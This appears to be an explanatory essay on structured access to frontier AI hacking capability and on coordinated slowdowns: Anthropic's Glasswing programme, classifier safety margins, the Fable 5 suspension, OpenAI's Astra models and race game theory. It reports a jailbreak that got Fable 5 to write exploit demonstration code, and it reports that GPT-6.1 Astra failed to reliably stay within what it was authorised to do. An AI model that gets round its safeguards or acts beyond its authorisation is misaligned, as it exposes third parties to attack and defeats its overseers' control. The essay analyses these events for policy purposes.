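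The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of the details, which hid them from attackers but would let Anthropic prove later what it had known.

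Once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A scan that used 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $750. Many organisations could afford the scan but couldn't afford to hire programmers to fix the problems it found.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity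 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

These criteria favour suppliers whose repairs protect many other people, which is sensible when places are scarce, but they exclude almost every individual school, hospital and town council. The countries were also close to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders could not check whether it had applied its criteria fairly.

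Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A bank with the model could secure its systems before a rival bank without it, so a safety programme also gave some companies a commercial advantage. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time, or one for every thousand if "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000.

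The access restrictions weren't secure either. Members of a private online group reached Mythos Preview through the permissions of someone who worked for an outside supplier, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos finisce nelle mani sbagliate, Anthropic indaga*. They said they had used it for ordinary work such as building websites. Anthropic investigated and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Some security researchers concluded that if criminals obtained the model, companies outside the programme would have no equal defence. Those companies therefore had a reason to want a public release, although it would also have given the model to every other criminal.

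In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts such as Glasswing "important but insufficient" without the wider investment in resilience they recommend.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody it knew of had developed safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level hacking skills to everyone. A week later it released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, which blocked most cybersecurity functions but kept the model's other abilities.

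Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check each request to Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they look for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to distil the model or build cutting-edge AI. Fable can then refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model and tell the user. Blocking distillation and work on cutting-edge AI may slow dangerous AI development, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the motives can be hard to separate.

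Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose users make 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow margin** (blocks 99% of harmful and 2% of harmless requests) | 10 | about 200,000 |
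| **Wide margin** (blocks 99.9% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests) | 1 | about 500,000 |

Stopping nine more harmful requests means blocking 300,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if each of the nine could shut down a power grid, but not if answering them would only reveal facts found in a textbook. Programmers are affected most, since ordinary debugging can look like a search for security weaknesses.

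Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next generation. Mythos 5.1 is identical to Fable 5.1 except that it has more permissive safeguards for vetted people and organisations (Liu, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). People can apply through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. On 6 October, Anthropic divided the cybersecurity programme into three tiers so that security teams could apply for the level of access they needed for their work. Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

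This is closer to Shevlane's proposal than the original Glasswing was, because any qualifying professional can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic still writes the criteria and judges the applications.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the American government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

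The cause was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

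If Anthropic's account is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those skills from attackers. The company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers can check it by testing the models it listed. The government also had to decide before anyone had done those tests. A narrow jailbreak can be an early sign of a broader one, and officials who waited for proof of serious harm might have acted too late.

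Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to government control itself. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every one. It still wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair rules. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* likewise concludes that the main lesson was that no set process existed for approving frontier models.

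*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5 but returned before it because officials could rely on knowing who its users were. Foreign partners waited longer. On 30 June the government lifted its controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

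The episode showed a benefit and a drawback of structured access. A company could withdraw a model worldwide within hours, which would have been impossible with open weights. But people who had built the model into their work lost it for 19 days through no fault of their own. Without a published procedure, outsiders also have difficulty telling a security decision from a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Earlier in the year, the department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove recounts.

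Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first two. If the government had already accepted such a scale, it might have required a fix instead of suspending the model.

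### OpenAI's Astra models

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI was even more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. When it tightened security in August, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new rules. Platformer called this the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting internal use of its own model. Even a fully closed model can therefore have several levels of access.

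In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described Astra as its first model at the "critical" level of cyber capability. The company began a wider release in September but limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). As with Fable and Mythos, most people could use the model's general capability without the part OpenAI considered most dangerous.

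The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a different problem. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Vetting users would not solve this, because even if a trustworthy hospital asked such a model to test the hospital's own network, the model might attack someone else's. Tiered access reduces the danger of misuse, but a developer also needs to know that the model will do only what honest users ask.

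### What a four-month head start buys

Suppose a developer shares a new model with selected defenders, and open-weight models match it four months later, slightly longer than the three-month lag Epoch estimated in 2025. A company's software has 1,000 serious flaws. The model finds them all immediately, and the company can repair 150 a month. Attackers can't find the flaws until they have an equally good model.

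The table gives the resulting danger in *flaw-months*, where one flaw-month is one flaw that stays open for one month while attackers can find it. If *F* flaws remain when attackers catch up and the company repairs *R* a month, the total is *F*² / (2*R*).

| | Flaws left when attackers catch up | Flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 1,000 | 3,333 |
| Company gets it four months early | 400 | 533 |
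| Company gets it two months early | 700 | 1,633 |
| Company gets it when attackers do | 1,000 | 3,333 |
| Four months early, with repairs twice as fast | 0 | 0 |

The four-month head start lets the company fix 60% of the flaws but avoid 84% of the danger, because it also finishes the remaining repairs sooner. A company that joins halfway through benefits much less. The organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June had waited about eight weeks longer than the original partners.

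For a company outside the programme, withholding the model only delays the same danger by four months. The company can still use that time to patch flaws if it has weaker tools. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, which uses a publicly available model, helped people patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Faster repairs can matter as much as a longer wait before release. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations warned that defenders would probably be overwhelmed in the near term for the same reason. If a developer gives defenders only a better way to find flaws, they may have more flaws to fix and no more people to fix them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos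 5 to more defenders* describes an August offer of $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects repair and redesign their software.

Customers also have to install the repairs. A hospital that updates its software at the end of the third month would receive 450 repairs. When attackers catch up a month later, it would still have 550 open flaws, even though its supplier had only 400. Attackers can also study a published repair to learn where the flaw was, which makes it more dangerous to install repairs late.

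The calculation assumes that nobody with bad intentions gets the model early, through a leak or by building one as capable. It also depends on the length of the lead. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. With a six-month lead, the company in the example would have only 100 flaws left and 33 flaw-months of danger. The last two months therefore remove much less danger than the first four, and the developer has to compare that gain with the useful work everyone else could have done with the model.

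### Free versions, auctions and privacy

Zuckerberg's release plan for Meta presumes the opposite, that people should have access unless there is a very good reason to restrict it. Free hosted versions would help most people more than open weights, since few own a computer that could run a frontier model. Goertzel's objection would still apply, because users would depend on Meta's computers.

In the essay that Meta published in August, Zuckerberg says that an auction for people who want more computing power will "guarantee that everyone gets the lowest price possible". He doesn't explain the rules. In one common kind of auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid. Suppose Meta can run 100 large jobs in an hour and 150 people want one, with bids of $1, $2 and so on up to $150. The top 100 bidders each pay $50, including the person who bid $150.

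The price is the lowest possible only for the capacity that Meta chooses to sell. If it moved enough chips from research to run 140 jobs, the price would fall to $10. Prices would therefore depend as much on how Meta divided its computing power as on the auction rules. An auction could also leave some defenders without help when they most needed it. During a widespread cyberattack, thousands of organisations would want to scan their systems at once, which would raise the price just as a small hospital had to bid. Meta could prevent this by reserving capacity for emergencies.

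Zuckerberg's promise of a fully private mode creates a harder problem for safety, because structured access relies partly on watching how people use a model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has real drawbacks. If even Meta could not see what people did in private mode, its staff could not search past requests for signs of an attack. Automatic classifiers might still block dangerous requests without showing them to anyone, but it would be harder to discover which ones the classifiers had missed.

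A developer could allow private use of weaker models and require some monitoring for the strongest capabilities. That would give most people the privacy Zuckerberg promises for most purposes. It would also create the kind of tiers he distrusts, because the most powerful tools would be available only to people who accept monitoring.

### Early access for government and other defenders

Zuckerberg wants developers to share unfinished models with the government as *checkpoints*, copies saved partway through training. He accepts that the government might also need some period of advantage, and that an American laboratory with a lead of more than a few months might be right to spend longer on safety.

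The proposal is useful because it would let the government work on defenses while the model is still being trained. If the government received a capable checkpoint two months before an open release, it would be in a similar position to the company in the table with a two-month lead. But an unfinished model may miss flaws that the finished one can find, and developers often add important skills late in training. Its safeguards may not be ready either. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target, so it would be safest to let officials use the checkpoint on the developer's servers.

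Anthropic has similarly promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Company staff will work alongside the partners, who can test whether the safeguards work. They couldn't do that with a checkpoint that didn't have them yet. Developers could combine the two plans, using checkpoints for early repairs and a nearly finished model for the final tests.

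Neither plan would help a school or a small hospital much unless the government shares what it learns. Both would give officials powerful hacking tools before anyone else could defend against them. A government that found a flaw in a foreign telephone network might exploit it rather than report it. An agreement on early access could require officials to report flaws to the people who can repair them, and have courts or legislators review any exceptions.

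The case for giving defenders access first is strongest when they can repair weaknesses quickly and the developer has a real lead. Both conditions held reasonably well for software in 2026, though slow repairs wasted some of the advantage. The case is much weaker when a free model can already do the same, or when a temporary restriction has no end date and becomes a permanent privilege.

Someone also has to choose which defenders get access. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body drawn from the public and private sectors might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals from organisations it had turned away and reserve places for those with the weakest defences. It would still rely on developers for the models, so it would need a binding promise of access before the next dangerous model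 was ready.

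## Whether one developer or country can choose alone

A developer controls who may use its own models but not what its rivals build. A common argument against aiming for less than maximal capability is that somebody else will build the most capable system anyway, so a cautious developer would lose customers and influence without making people safer. Even then, there would still be a reason to build broadly useful AI, because a good medical tool helps patients whatever other companies build. Whether the argument is right about safety depends on what each competitor gains by racing and how much danger it expects.

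### The race as a payoff table

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race towards the most capable system or hold back. In each pair of these invented numbers, the first is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The economist Kaushik Basu, among others, applies it to AI, and he warns that companies acting only in their own interest may produce the worst outcome for everyone.

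The table leaves out loss of control. Suppose each side would lose 100 if it happened, and that its probability is 5% if one developer races and 7% if both do. Each side's expected loss is then 7 if both race and 5 if only one does, including for the developer that held back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now does better by holding back if B does (6 instead of 4), but still does slightly better by racing if B races (−2 instead of −3). This is a *coordination problem*, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If *h* is the probability that B holds back, A expects 9*h* − 3 from holding back and 6*h* − 2 from racing, so *h* only has to be above 1/3 for holding back to be the better choice.

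If two racers instead created a 10% risk, each would get −5, and A would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The choice therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds, as well as on the total danger. People who say that a rival will build the system anyway assume that their own effort adds little danger.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If B sees no danger, it believes the payoffs in the first table apply, so it races. A believes those in the second table apply but expects B to race, so it races too. A worried side can therefore end up racing because its rival is unconvinced, and good evidence about the danger might help as much as a treaty.

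Real developers also choose again every few months, which makes restraint less risky, because a developer can speed up again if its rivals don't slow down. But there are more than two developers, and each additional one is one more rival the others have to trust.

### The letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being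 Able to Pace*. Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. Such an agreement wouldn't require anyone to pause until a model failed, so companies might accept it more readily than a general slowdown.

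In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly behaved group of agents can do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

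Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
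2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. That step could do the most to turn a race into mutual restraint, because evaluators can raise each developer's confidence in the others. In the second table, a developer that raised its estimate of *h* from 20% to 50% would switch from racing to holding back. But evaluators need enough access to do this, and Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

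### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces misuse but doesn't slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

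Zuckerberg rejected the idea that developers must act together. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also repeated his view that companies should use most of their computing power to serve people.

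Meta's delay is evidence that a company can hold back alone, but it concerned one product, and a company can delay a product while continuing its research at full speed. Liability also gives too little protection against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is at most $10 billion. The company therefore has an incentive to spend too little on prevention.

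### Could a slowdown be an illegal cartel?

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as restricting output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Amodei therefore asked the government to grant a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety.

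Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, objected within days. Without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. He called this his personal opinion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that companies could already discuss safety without a waiver.

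The disagreement is partly about two different activities, sharing safety information and coordinating development or releases. In 2014 the American authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and officials suggest that AI developers could do something similar. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company can probably tell a competitor about a dangerous flaw legally, but an agreement between them to postpone their next models may be illegal.

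Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable because a safety agreement can look like a cartel from outside. In both, companies agree to do less, which may make their existing products more profitable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only rich companies could easily afford to follow the new rules. A law could address part of this concern by applying only to the most capable models, which small companies can't afford to train anyway.

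Companies and politicians kept seeking an antitrust exemption. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### Waiting periods and shared thresholds

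On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from an agreement between companies to legislation. He rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on self-improvement, and pacing in general. Companies don't have to make a deal with their competitors to obey a law, so legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem. It would also bind companies that wouldn't join a voluntary agreement.

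The main speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

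Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait after each would add 84 days in total, whereas the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer Amodei would wait if his rivals had to wait too.

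OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether others follow similar standards.

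OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Pachocki, its chief scientist, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not specify who would check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules. In terms of the payoff table, the plan gives developers a common definition of holding back but little new reason to believe that others are doing it.

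### Power from spreading a technology

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so the race argument would still apply between countries. People who make this argument usually assume that the country with the most capable AI will be the most powerful. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain lasting power from a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, mainly by spreading it through the whole economy.

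Ding opposes the theory that a country rises by inventing first and dominating the new industries. He argues that a general-purpose technology raises productivity slowly, because thousands of firms must adapt it to their own work. These firms need many ordinary engineers more than they need a few brilliant inventors. The country that trains those engineers becomes more productive across many industries, and can eventually turn its wealth into military and political power.

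Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was strong in chemistry and other new sciences, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production more widely, helped by its training of mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economic power. A century later, Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, and many expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms adopted computers more broadly, helped by graduates of the country's many computer science courses, and Japan never caught up.

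A country with weaker AI could gain more than a country with the best system if its people used AI for more of their work. In an invented example, the best system raises productivity by 30% wherever people use it, and they use it for 20% of all work, so total productivity rises by 6%. A weaker system raises productivity by 20%, but people use it for 60% of all work, so the total rises by 12%.

Three revolutions are a small sample, and other things also affected which countries rose. Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, so it hardly applies to a weapon that could decide a conflict in weeks. But it weakens the claim that a country that comes second in AI research must become poor or powerless.

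### AI Plus and the American plan

China's government has set explicit targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for new smart devices, AI agents and similar products. That rate could rise because people buy phones with AI built in, even if they do nothing useful with it. Ding has also argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, so it may struggle to achieve the kind of adoption that raises productivity.

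American policy puts more emphasis on leadership. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and the president used it to call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Each country nevertheless pursues both goals. The American plan identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck and encourages open-weight models. The Chinese plan includes work on stronger foundation models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. China's emphasis on adoption may also be partly a necessity, because American export controls limit its access to the best chips.

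Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, a technology researcher, criticised the American emphasis on AGI in a New York Times essay in August 2025. They argued that Silicon Valley was so attached to AGI that it was alienating the public and neglecting uses of existing AI. Because nobody knew when AGI would arrive and China was already putting current models to work, they feared that the United States could fall behind even while it had the best models. They wanted American companies to spread useful AI more widely, but did not ask them to stop frontier research.

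### Could a lead in research compound?

Their critics can reply that AI, unlike earlier technologies, may help to invent its own successors. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. A country ahead in research might then pull further ahead each month, and a country that had concentrated on adoption might never catch up.

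Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and AI doubles the speed of research once models reach the leader's present level. Over the next six months, the leader makes a year's progress at the old pace, while the follower makes six months' progress. The gap in ability doubles, from six months of progress at the old pace to twelve. The follower then gets the same help, so it still reaches each level six months after the leader, but the gap in ability would grow again with every further acceleration.

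How much this matters depends on what a country could do with six months of much more capable AI. Its factories and hospitals would benefit a little earlier. If it could disable a rival's data centres during that time, it might make its lead permanent, and Ding's theory would be a poor guide. Diminishing returns and copying would shorten such a lead, and sabotage might too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argue that countries would attack a rival's AI project before letting it achieve dominance. An all-out attempt to gain a lead could therefore start a conflict before the country is far enough ahead to win it.

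Amodei accepts part of the race argument. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would combine talks with strict controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. These controls might give the United States time to slow down, but they make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The American and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

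Basu also wants a global agreement, but he sees no reason for the United States to push ahead without one. He points out that the United States is the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, that it did so when no other country had them, and that restraint followed after the Soviet Union built its own. His comparison weakens the assumption that one country's monopoly is safe. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a bomb does not act on its own, and two countries with uncontrollable AI would be in more danger than one.

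### What a developer can choose without an agreement

A developer with a lead can give up some of it for safety and still be ahead. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei says it probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by doing so. Its six-week training delay is shorter. A leader's delay also slows rivals that copy its models, since they must wait longer for the next one, but it doesn't slow a rival that is almost level and runs its own experiments.

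Outsiders can't easily check such decisions. Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The delay probably happened, because the company reported that it lasted more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. A developer could make its restraint more convincing by publishing the planned date in advance and letting an embedded evaluator confirm when training begins. It could also promise to extend the delay for as long as its rivals accept a similar one. That would give rivals a reason to join and limit the developer's loss if they refused.

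Investors may object to lost revenue, and the same prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares still rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. A six-month delay would be a harder test of investors' patience.

A developer can make other choices without leading the race. It can refuse to let its models train their successors unsupervised, tell rivals about dangerous flaws, support a law that would bind everyone, or reserve computing power for people who can't pay. The makers of Apertus and BLOOM were never close to building the most capable system, so they had no lead to lose by working on languages that larger companies had neglected.
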